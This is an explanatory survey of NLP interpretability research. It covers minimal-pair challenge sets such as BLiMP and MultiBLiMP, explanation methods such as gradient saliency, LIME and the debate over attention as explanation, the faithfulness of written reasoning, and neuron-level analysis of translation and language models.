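Sennrich (2017) applied the same comparison to translation. A system receives a source sentence with two candidate translations, one of which contains a deliberate error, and computes the probability of each. It passes if it gives the correct translation the higher probability. Sennrich used simple rules, such as switching a verb between singular and plural, to produce close to 100,000 of these contrastive pairs. They cover subject-verb agreement, agreement inside noun phrases, verb particles, polarity (whether a statement is positive or negative) and the transliteration of names. A system can pass on a pair and still produce neither candidate when it translates freely.

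BLiMP (2020), by Warstadt and colleagues, extended minimal pairs to a broad range of English grammar. It has 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs each. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which presents a Russian set, groups these types under 12 phenomena, from irregular verbs to structures that a question word cannot move out of. BLiMP's pairs come from templates and a dictionary. For other languages, researchers have translated the dictionary and adapted the templates, or collected examples from linguistics publications. RuBLiMP uses sentences from open text corpora, and its designers tried to exclude those that models might have seen in training.

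HANS (2019), by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, uses 30,000 template-based examples to test whether natural language inference models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. BERT did well on the standard test data but scored far below 50% on the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Guessing would score about 50%, so the much lower score suggests that BERT was using the shortcuts.

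Ettinger (2020) adapted sentences from psycholinguistic experiments on people to test BERT's use of common sense, semantic roles and negation. BERT gave "bird" a high probability in "A robin is a ___". In "A robin is not a ___", it still gave "bird" a higher probability than a word that would have made the sentence true.

CheckList (2020), by Ribeiro and colleagues, is a procedure for writing tests. Developers list the capabilities a system needs and write up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind checks simple cases with known answers. The second changes something irrelevant, such as a place name in a review, and requires the output to stay the same. The third makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding a complaint must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The last two kinds need no labelled data. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost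 three times as many bugs as those who did not.

| Set | Task | Phenomena | Language | Size | Construction | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg | Predicting verb number | Agreement | English | Over 1 million | Extracted from text | Accuracy |
| Sennrich | Translation | Five properties | English to German | Close to 100,000 | Errors added by rule | Probability of two translations |
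| HANS | Inference | Three shortcuts | English | 30,000 | Templates | Accuracy |
| BLiMP | Language modelling | 12 phenomena | English | 67,000 | Templates | Probability of two sentences |
| Ettinger | Filling blanks | Common sense, roles, negation | English | A few hundred | Adapted from human experiments | Predicted words and their probabilities |

### What outputs cannot show

A correct output does not show how the model produced it. LSTM language models, for example, give too much weight to the number of the first noun in a sentence. This noun is often the subject, so the models get many answers right for the wrong reason. Linzen and Baroni are therefore cautious about the near-human result in Italian. They conclude that the Italian sentences probably did not require a full grammar, since such networks had failed on embedded clauses in other tests.

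Researchers can rule out a particular shortcut by adding sentences in which it gives the wrong answer, but the model may use others they haven't thought of. To find the process it actually uses, they have to look inside the model. Lakretz and colleagues did this by switching off the units of the LSTM from the 2018 agreement study one at a time. They found a small mechanism that follows syntax, and separate units that depend only on the distance between words. This explained why the network had more trouble with "like" than with "is" in "The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall".

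Failures are also ambiguous, since a constructed sentence may be difficult because of its unusual words rather than its grammar. Marvin and Linzen (2018) found that LSTMs did badly on sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", which are rare in ordinary text. Natural sentences avoid this problem, but they contain accidental regularities that a network can exploit. Gulordava and colleagues compromised by using nonsense sentences, which have natural structures but no meaning that could help the network.

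A more extreme case is JBLiMP, a Japanese set on which models scored as low as 17% for some phenomena. The models consistently gave a higher probability to the sentences that linguists reject, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the models or the sentence pairs are at fault. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) left these phenomena out because it needed a check of basic competence.

Belinkov and Glass consider it tricky to judge a model by a challenge set because some designers deliberately choose extreme cases. Whether a system should handle these cases depends on its purpose. They recommend comparing the model with people on the same items, which at least shows whether the task is reasonable.

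The result may also apply only to the network tested. Wilcox and colleagues (2018) tested two LSTMs with similar architectures and training texts on a constraint that permits "I know who the family bought the painting by last year" but not "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction". One network accepted both sentences and the other rejected both.

### Five methods on one phenomenon

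*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compared behavioural tests and probes directly, using negative polarity items. These are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a licensor, for instance a negation. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not, because it has no licensor. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is also unacceptable, because "any" is outside the negation's scope, the part of the sentence in which the negation can license such words.

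Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing environment. For all but one environment, they independently varied whether a licensor is present, whether a polarity item is present, and whether the item's position is within the licensor's scope. They then applied five methods to BERT.

| Method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability classification | A fine-tuned classifier labels single sentences | Perfect after training on the same environment, much weaker on some new ones |
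| Absolute minimal pairs | The classifier labels both sentences correctly | Weaker for licensors and scope |
| Gradient minimal pairs | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect |
| Filling a blank | BERT gives the acceptable word the higher probability, without fine-tuning | 76% to 93% for polarity items, more variable for licensors |
| Probing | A probe predicts each feature from frozen representations | Nearly perfect for the presence of a licensor, inconsistent for scope |

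The probes suggest that BERT often failed to represent scope, although the gradient pairs alone would suggest that it had learned the phenomenon, including scope. The probes' success with licensors is weak evidence, because a baseline that ignores word order did just as well.

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. A classifier that scores the acceptable sentence 0.9 and the unacceptable one 0.7 passes the gradient test but fails the absolute test, because it labels both sentences acceptable. The gradient test also compares two sentences that differ only in scope, whereas a probe has to detect scope in a single sentence. The model may therefore encode scope even when the probe's result is weak.

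Of the five methods, only the blank-filling test measured the behaviour, or outputs, of BERT as Google had released it. Three others used a classifier that had received extra training on acceptability, so they measured the behaviour of that classifier.

The labels were also open to dispute, as native speakers who rated 500 of the sentences agreed with them 82.8% of the time. For quantifiers such as "every", they accepted only 55% of the sentences labelled acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods, since a harder task can reveal differences hidden by a good overall result, and an easier task can reveal knowledge hidden by a poor one.

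### Minimal pairs in 101 languages

MultiBLiMP contains 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages, all on agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. Jumelet and colleagues built it with a program that finds a subject and its verb in an annotated sentence and replaces the verb with a form that differs in number, person or gender.

This works only if the new sentence is ungrammatical. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the annotated texts it did so 84% of the time when the subject came first. A model that had learned Turkish well would fail such a pair. The program calculates how often subjects and verbs agree in each language and discards the conditions in which a statistical test rules out strict agreement.

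Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The best two, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B, averaged 90.2%, and all models did worse on languages with little text on the web. The Goldfish models, small models each trained on one language, did significantly better than every large model on 14 languages. Errors were also more common when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the incorrect one. Some failures therefore depend on how the model splits words, and may have little to do with its ability to handle agreement.

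*Copy First, Translate Later* calls the benchmark fairly simple, noting that Goldfish models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder phenomenon, polarity items, with more than 12,000 pairs in 33 languages. It notes that BLiMP's 7,000 pairs on polarity items all use the word "ever". Gemma-3-27B did best of the multilingual models tested. The models had most trouble with low-resource languages and with pairs that could not be solved from short word sequences.

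Güven and colleagues also asked people to review samples of the pairs in 17 languages. Of 638 judgements, 61 (9.6%) flagged a pair as lacking the intended contrast. The rate was 20% for German and 30% for English, where a changed sentence is often still acceptable under another reading. These rates probably overstate the share of faulty pairs in the whole set, because a third of a typical sample was made up of the pairs on which models had most strongly favoured the wrong sentence. The researchers corrected or removed the flagged pairs and regenerated the data where an error was systematic. Isolated errors may remain outside the samples, and a model could be marked wrong on those pairs because the test itself is faulty.

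### Prompts and probabilities

Researchers can also directly ask models that follow instructions which of two sentences is grammatical. Jumelet and colleagues summarise the debate over this method. Dentella and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 this way and found its abilities lacking. Hu and colleagues (2024) replied that comparing probabilities may give better results. Song and colleagues (2025) found that the success of prompting depends strongly on model size, and that for larger models it works better than comparing probabilities.

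To answer a prompt about whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to understand the question and apply its knowledge of grammar to the quoted sentence, so a small model may fail for reasons unrelated to the grammar. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the sentence doesn't require it to answer a question, but that probability also depends on word frequency, plausibility and tokenization.

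Probabilities are harder to interpret after post-training, the stage that turns a model into a chat assistant. In MultiBLiMP, the chat version of Gemma3-27B scored 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for the base version, and across all models post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that linguistic competence can deteriorate at this stage. The drop may also occur because a chat model's probabilities are adapted to writing replies and are a poorer guide to its knowledge of isolated sentences. Testing the same chat models with both methods would help separate the two explanations.

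A set of sentence pairs may suit only one method of testing a model. LINDSEA, a set for Indonesian and Tamil, includes pairs in which both sentences may be grammatical but only one is plausible. Its designers tested models by prompting and did not validate the set for comparing sentence probabilities. *Copy First, Translate Later* therefore could not use it that way, and found no comparable alternative for Indonesian.

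## Explaining predictions, local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

A challenge set measures how often a model handles a phenomenon correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Danilevsky and colleagues classify explanations from the point of view of a user who wants to know this, and intend their survey as a resource for developers.

### Two axes and four boxes

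The survey sorts explanations into four categories using two distinctions. The first is between local explanations, which cover one prediction, and global explanations, which cover the model's predictive process as a whole. The second is between self-explaining methods, which produce the explanation while making the prediction, from information the model computes anyway, and post-hoc methods, which need an extra operation after the prediction.

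| Box | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local, self-explaining | 35 | Attention weights that highlight words in a clinical text |
| Local, post-hoc | 11 | LIME, which fits a simpler model around one prediction |
| Global, post-hoc | 3 | A taxonomy derived from a trained network's embeddings |
| Global, self-explaining | 1 | A model that learns readable rules for negation |

Of the 50 papers, 46 are labelled local and only 4 global. Each paper has a single label, based on its main emphasis. Sydorova and colleagues (2019), for instance, presented both post-hoc and self-explaining methods, but their paper is labelled only as self-explaining.

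Danilevsky and colleagues also separate three aspects of an explanation that researchers often mix up. The technique is the general kind of justification, the operation is the calculation behind it, and the visualization is what the user sees. If a system highlights words in a medical record, for example, the technique may be feature importance, the operation attention and the visualization a heatmap. The survey distinguishes five techniques:

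- Feature importance (29 papers) scores parts of the input by their importance for the output.
- A surrogate model (8) is a second, usually simpler model that imitates the first.
- Declarative induction (7) produces rules, trees or programs that people can read.
- Provenance (3) shows steps by which the system derived its answer.
- Example-driven explanations (3) present similar cases, usually from labelled data.

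All 29 papers on feature importance use highlighting to display their scores. But a heatmap looks the same whether the scores come from attention or gradients, so users can't tell from the display how far to trust the scores.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in a word's vector. Let S_y(x) be the score a classifier gives to label y before it turns the scores into probabilities, and let x_i be the numbers in the word's vector x. For a small change Δx:

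S_y(x + Δx) ≈ S_y(x) + Σ_i (∂S_y/∂x_i) Δx_i

The derivative ∂S_y/∂x_i is the saliency of one number in the vector. Sun and colleagues give two ways to combine these derivatives into a score for the whole word:

Score(w) = √(Σ_i (∂S_y/∂x_i)²)

Score(w) = |Σ_i x_i ∂S_y/∂x_i|

Suppose the vector is (0.5, −1) and the derivatives are 0.6 and 0.8. The first formula gives √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the second gives |0.3 − 0.8| = 0.5. Neither result shows whether the word counted for or against the label.

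Because the approximation only holds for small changes, it can miss an important word. For example, an output might equal an input x until x reaches 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) developed integrated gradients to solve this problem. Their method averages the derivative along the path from a neutral baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output.

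Different methods can highlight different words in the same text. Sun and colleagues reproduce a film review that begins "the movie is not that bad, ringo lam sucks". Integrated gradients highlighted "bad", "sucks" and "hate", while two other gradient-based methods largely missed them. Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients worked well here, but they judge this by the words a person would choose, which may not be the words the model relied on.

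### LIME, with an example

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the model's outputs. It removes random words from a text, records the model's prediction for each variant, and fits a simple model that predicts these outputs from the words that remain.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "dull but charming" a 73% probability of being positive, and LIME tries four variants:

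| Text | "dull" | "but" | "charming" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull but charming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| but charming | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| dull charming | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| dull but | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| but | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the version that Madsen and colleagues describe, the simple model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

min over w of −(1/k) Σ_i [p_i log q_i + (1 − p_i) log(1 − q_i)] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

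q_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · z_i))

Here k is the number of texts, p_i is the classifier's probability for text i, z_i is its row of zeros and ones, and q_i is the regression's estimate. Without the penalty, the best weights are −1 for "dull", 0 for "but" and 2 for "charming". For the full review they add up to 1, so the regression's estimate is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The user learns that "charming" counted for the positive label and "dull" against it. The penalty, with strength λ, shrinks the weights and sets those of unimportant words to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

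The weights fit perfectly only because each word in the example has a fixed effect. In real text, a word's effect often depends on its neighbours. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a weight for "not" in "The movie is not good" is a poor guide to its effect in "The weather is not bad". LIME's inventors later proposed Anchors, which looks for a set of words that usually keeps the prediction the same when the other words change.

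The variants can also be unlike anything the model normally receives. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which this made LIME's explanations less faithful, meaning that they reflected the process behind the prediction less accurately. A dishonest developer could exploit the difference by training a model to behave acceptably on the variants and unfairly on real inputs.

### The dispute over attention

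Danilevsky and colleagues use attention as their example of a local self-explaining method, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much it explains. In most of the classifiers in the dispute, an attention layer assigns a weight α_i to each hidden state h_i of a recurrent network and passes the sum Σ_i α_i h_i to the output layer. A large weight may not mean that the word at position i is important, because h_i also contains information about other words. For example, a large weight on "performances" may be due to "brilliant" earlier in the sentence.

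Jain and Wallace tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing single words. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such alternatives easily, and concluded that the original weights can't be a faithful explanation.

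In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever the earlier layers had done to the words. In classifiers that predicted the topics of questions and the ratings in reviews, they set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight.

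Removing the largest weight usually had more effect. But in the main recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, even though these models typically weighed ten or fewer sentences. Part of the reason may be that a question about sport often contains several sentences that reveal its topic, so the classifier can identify the topic without any one of them.

Serrano and Smith therefore also removed inputs in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by attention usually worked better than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the texts. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

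In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The alternatives were also unsurprising, because a binary classifier reduces a text to a single number, and many different weightings of a film review, which averaged 179 tokens in the data, lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation, even if it is not the only one.

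"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests for recurrent classifiers. The first gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. Attention was hardly needed on these datasets, so the paper excluded them from the rest of its argument.

For the second test, they retrained the classifier from eight random starting points. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights changed little. On Diabetes, a set of hospital discharge summaries, the weights for patients without the diagnosis already varied widely. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that this variation makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable. It also gives a user less reason to rely on the weights from any single training run.

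The third test used a simpler network that processes each word without context and combines the results with weights supplied from outside. If the recurrent model's attention identifies important words, its weights should help this network too. For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They then used these alternative weights in the simpler network. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

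| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than equal weights on all four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. On three datasets, the adversary's weights were much less useful than the originals, which supports the view that they are not an equally good explanation. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights did just as well, which is an exception to the abstract's general statement that the alternatives perform poorly on this test.

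The test also does not measure faithfulness directly. It shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but the recurrent model may have based its prediction on context stored in other words' hidden states. Serrano and Smith's removals are more direct evidence because they change the model's own computation.

Later results suggest that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task and the model. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention agreed with other importance measures and human judgements on tasks with two input texts, but was not a faithful explanation on tasks with one. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, showed that trained attention models can be accurate but fail to identify the part of the input responsible for the output. Others tried to make attention more faithful, for example by forcing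 most weights to zero. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers needed attention for this purpose when saliency methods already existed.

Researchers still use attention as an explanation, but more cautiously. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the most attended sentences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models that were told not to use a word. When the word was very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't explain why some attempts failed, although averaging over all heads could hide a difference in a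 single head. The paper describes attention as a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information the model uses.

### How well the boxes hold up

Attention meets the definition of "self-explaining" because the weights are available as soon as the model makes its prediction, but this does not establish that the weights explain the prediction. Madsen and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people need to verify a claim of inherent interpretability before relying on it. The label is therefore best understood as describing when an explanation becomes available.

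Even on that reading, the boundary is unclear. Danilevsky and colleagues list gradient saliency as both local post-hoc and local self-explaining, although its derivatives require an additional calculation. Sun and colleagues, who call the two categories "joint" and "post-hoc", list it only as post-hoc. They put one kernel-based method in both categories because its kernel is trained with the classifier but its relevance scores come afterwards. The division into 35 self-explaining and 11 post-hoc papers thus depends partly on judgement.

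The survey found few global papers because it focuses on justifying predictions, as Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge. In their conclusion, however, they call the low number possibly surprising and suggest that the field may have neglected rules and decision trees, which are explainable as a whole. The count can't support this suggestion, since the survey leaves out research on a model's general behaviour, which includes most probing studies.

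Local explanations can also be combined into a global one. SP-LIME, from the inventors of LIME, selects a small number of texts whose explanations together cover the features that matter most to the model. Madsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to identify the better of two classifiers, one of which had learned from biased data. With SP-LIME's selection, 89% chose correctly, compared with 75% with randomly selected texts.

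### Three other schemes

Madsen and colleagues order their post-hoc methods by how they communicate an explanation, from concrete to abstract. Local explanations can present important input words, adversarial examples, influential training examples or counterfactuals (inputs changed so that their correct label also changes), or they can be written as sentences. Global ones can present relations between words, representative examples, linguistic information or rules.

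Between local and global explanations, Madsen and colleagues add class explanations, which concern one kind of output. For example, Vig and colleagues compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that" and looked for the attention heads responsible for the difference. The scheme also sorts methods by the information they need, from the model's outputs alone to full access to its weights, so a reader who has only a commercial model's outputs can see which methods are possible.

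Sun and colleagues first classify methods by the source of their evidence. Training-based methods find the training examples responsible for a prediction. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the error on a test input would change if the model had been trained without a particular example. Test-based methods, including saliency and attention, find the parts of the input responsible for the prediction. Hybrid methods first find the important part of the input and then the training examples that made it important. This makes it easier to trace mislabelled training data, which word scores alone can't reveal.

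Luo and colleagues sort local methods into feature importance, natural language explanations, and probing. Probing fits poorly in the local category because it shows what a representation contains in general, rather than explaining a single prediction. They also acknowledge that probing serves researchers, whereas the other methods are meant for ordinary users.

| Method | Danilevsky and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
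|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Local, self-explaining | Test-based, joint | Intrinsic, outside the scope | Feature importance |
| Gradient saliency | Local, in both boxes | Test-based, post-hoc | Local, input features | Feature importance |
| Generated text | Local, self-explaining | Test-based, joint | Local, post-hoc or intrinsic | Natural language |
| Probing | Mostly outside the scope | No category of its own | Global, linguistic information | Local, probing |

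### Written reasoning as an explanation

The surveys disagree most clearly about a system by Rajani and colleagues (2019), which writes explanations for its answers to common-sense questions. The researchers collected explanations from people and trained a language model to write similar ones. In one version, the model writes the explanation first and a classifier uses it to choose an answer. In the other, the model receives the answer and explains it. Danilevsky and colleagues classify the system as self-explaining, which matches the first version, while Madsen and colleagues classify it as post-hoc, which matches the second.

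The two versions produced nearly identical explanations, so Madsen and colleagues doubt that the explanations depend on the answer. Also, because the people who wrote the training examples knew nothing about the model's internal process, a model that imitates them may learn how people justify answers but nothing about its own computation.

The same distinctions apply to current language models that write out their reasoning. This text is local because it concerns one question. It is self-explaining, in the survey's sense, if the model writes it before the answer, and post-hoc if the user asks for reasons afterwards. In either case, the text may not be faithful to how the model produced its answer.

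When a language model writes its reasoning first, it can use that reasoning to produce the answer. If a second model receives only the explanation, the explanation must contain the information behind the answer. But a single model still has access to the original question and can answer from it directly. Camburu and colleagues found that a system that explained first and then predicted could produce explanations inconsistent with its predictions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a stronger association between label and explanation when a model produced both together. Luo and colleagues treat this as a sign of some faithfulness, but the association could also arise if the model chose the label first and then wrote a justification for it.

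An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. Danilevsky and colleagues compare two systems that solve mathematical word problems. One shows the operations that lead to the answer, but not how it derived them from the text. The other, by Ling and colleagues (2017), adds sentences describing the reasoning behind the formulas. These cover more of the process but do not explain how the network produced them.

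*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the 2026 patching study, provides some evidence about the computation itself. It copied hidden states from written reasoning into another run, and some had the intended effect. Those states therefore contain information the model can use, but the accompanying sentences may still describe it wrongly. Researchers can test the sentences by deleting or altering a step of the reasoning and letting the model continue to its answer, much as Serrano and Smith removed attention weights. If the answer changes, the model used the text. If it stays the same, the step may have been unnecessary, or other steps may have contained the same information.

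## Individual neurons as the unit of analysis

Saliency scores rank the words of an input, and most probes use a whole vector. Neither shows which of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector encode a property such as tense, or whether a few of them are enough to encode it. Sajjad and colleagues wrote their survey because earlier ones had concentrated on whole representations. Belinkov and Glass, for example, had split the research on neurons between visualization and miscellaneous methods, which made it hard to recognise as work on one question.

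Sajjad and colleagues distinguish three tasks: ranking neurons by their relevance to a given concept, finding the concepts that a given neuron represents, and finding sets of neurons that encode similar knowledge. A concept is any group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed" or names of cities. A focused neuron represents one concept by itself, while group neurons represent it only in combination.

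### The scheme of the neuron survey

The survey sorts the methods into five families.

| Family | Methods | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Inspecting a neuron's activations over sentences | Subjective, and too slow for a whole network |
| Corpus-based | Concept search, neuron search | Considers each neuron separately and misses groups |
| Probing-based | Linear and Gaussian classifiers | Needs annotated data, so it finds only predefined concepts |
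| Causation-based | Ablation, knowledge attribution | Too many combinations to ablate; attribution does not show what a neuron represents |
| Miscellaneous | Corpus generation, matrix factorization, clustering, multi-model search | People have to interpret the result |

It compares them by seven attributes: scope (local or global), input, output, scalability, the need for a human interpreter, the need for labelled data, and whether the interpretation is connected with the model's prediction.

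Researchers have checked their choice of neurons in five ways: ablation, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the chosen neurons, information-theoretic measures, concept selectivity, and human inspection. Concept selectivity is the difference between a neuron's average activation on sentences that contain the concept and on sentences that do not. It is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.

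Findings about individual neurons fall into two groups. The first, concept discovery, covers lexical concepts, linguistic concepts and the neurons most important to the model. For example, Kádár and colleagues found a neuron for electronic items such as cameras and laptops. The second, architectural analysis, covers how information is distributed across layers, how redundant it is, and how architectures differ. Durrani and colleagues reported in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) that more neurons specialise in words in lower layers and in syntax in higher layers. Dalvi and colleagues classed 85% of the neurons in pre-trained models as redundant.

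Sajjad and colleagues list four applications:

- Controlling a model's behaviour, for example by changing the tense of a translation.
- Distillation and efficiency. For several tasks, a classifier could work with less than 10% of the neurons and keep more than 97% of its performance.
- Domain adaptation. Gu and colleagues froze the neurons most important for general text and trained only the others on a new domain, so that the model did not forget what it had learned before.
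- Compositional explanations, which describe a neuron by combining concepts with logical operators such as "and" and "not".

They also name six open issues:

1. Most methods ignore the interaction between neurons.
2. Models may learn concepts that do not match the categories people have defined.
3. Few studies test whether the model uses the selected neurons in its predictions.
4. There are no standard benchmarks, so studies of the same model are not comparable.
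5. Different methods select different neurons, and nobody has established which method suits which concept.
6. Most applications are preliminary. Researchers do not know, for example, whether every concept can be manipulated.

### Reading the text that activates a neuron

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run a large corpus through the model, sort the words or passages by the neuron's activation, and look at the top of the list. Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word passages that activated each neuron most and manually named the concept the passages shared.

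*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) lists the top ten words for several neurons in an English-French translation network. For neuron 1925, nine are months and the tenth is "presidential". The list for neuron 1960 includes "no", "nothing" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal". A reader will naturally call these the month neuron and the negation neuron, and may overlook the words that do not fit.

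The list also depends on the corpus. Poerner and colleagues used an algorithm to generate text that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. One neuron that had seemed to represent horse racing turned out to respond to racing in general. However, generated text is often nonsensical, so it is hard to interpret without real examples.

### Ranking neurons with a linear probe

Dalvi and colleagues started from the concept instead. They recorded the activations of a trained network on 20,000 sentences, tagged the words automatically, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the tags. The probe learns one weight for each pair of neuron and tag, and a large weight, positive or negative, suggests that the neuron is relevant to the tag. Training minimises this loss:

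L(θ) = −Σ_i log P_θ(l_i | z_i) + λ_1 ‖θ‖_1 + λ_2 ‖θ‖_2²

Here z_i is the vector of activations for word i, l_i is its tag and θ contains the weights. The first penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in LIME, and favours a few focused neurons. The second is the sum of the squared weights. If two neurons carry the same information, this penalty is smaller when each gets half of the weight than when one gets all of it, so groups of such neurons keep nonzero weights. Using both penalties together is called elastic-net regularization.

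Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons for each tag by absolute weight and started a list with the top neurons that together made up a small percentage of the tag's total weight. They raised the percentage in steps, adding the new neurons to the end of the list. It took several dozen neurons each for nouns, verbs and adjectives to reach 25% of the total weight, but only a couple for the names of months.

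They tested the ranking by training new probes on only the top or bottom neurons. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of these probes and of a baseline that always chooses a word's most frequent tag.

| Network and task | All neurons | Baseline | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 92.8 |
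| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 73.4 | 87.8 |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9 | 91.6 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 |

On English parts of speech, the top tenth of the neurons in the translation network reaches 89.1% accuracy. This is about 95% of the full probe's accuracy but below the baseline, as is the result for the top fifth. The German result is stronger evidence, since the top tenth there beats the baseline by two points. The bottom tenth also does fairly well in the translation networks, so the information is spread widely, though unevenly.

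Ranking neurons by weight also partly reflects the scale of their activations, because a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations. Sajjad and colleagues recommend standardising the activations first.

### Correlating neurons across models

A linear probe can only find neurons for properties that someone has annotated. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, needed no annotation. They assumed that if a neuron is important for translation, separately trained networks will develop similar ones. They trained 18 LSTM networks, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English, all on different parts of their data. They then ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network:

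MaxCorr(x_i^m) = max over j and m′ ≠ m of |ρ(x_i^m, x_j^m′)|

In this formula, x_i^m is the activation of neuron i in network m over a set of words, and ρ is the correlation coefficient. One variant finds the neuron's best match in each other network and keeps the lowest of these correlations, so a neuron ranks high only if every other network has a counterpart. A second uses regression to predict the neuron from all the neurons in another network. The last, SVCCA, ranks directions in the vector space instead of single neurons.

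Bau and colleagues tested the rankings by ablation, setting the chosen neurons to zero while the network translated. In an English-Spanish network, removing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. In one of them, position accounted for 92% of the variance.

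Researchers can also use ablation to select which neurons to study, as in the agreement study by Lakretz and colleagues. Ablating every possible group of neurons quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of 768 neurons contains 294,528 pairs and more than 75 million sets of three. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as clustering similar neurons before removing them.

Bau and colleagues also changed activations to control the output. They selected the neuron that best predicted the tense of the translated verb, then set it to a value calculated from its average activations for past and present tense. Changing this single neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. With five neurons, they changed grammatical number in 37% of cases and gender in 21%. They suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense.

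When Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons in the order ranked by their linguistic probes, translation quality fell less than when they removed them in the order ranked by correlation. A neuron can thus be highly informative about parts of speech but matter little for translation.

### Gaussian probes and the choice of dimensions

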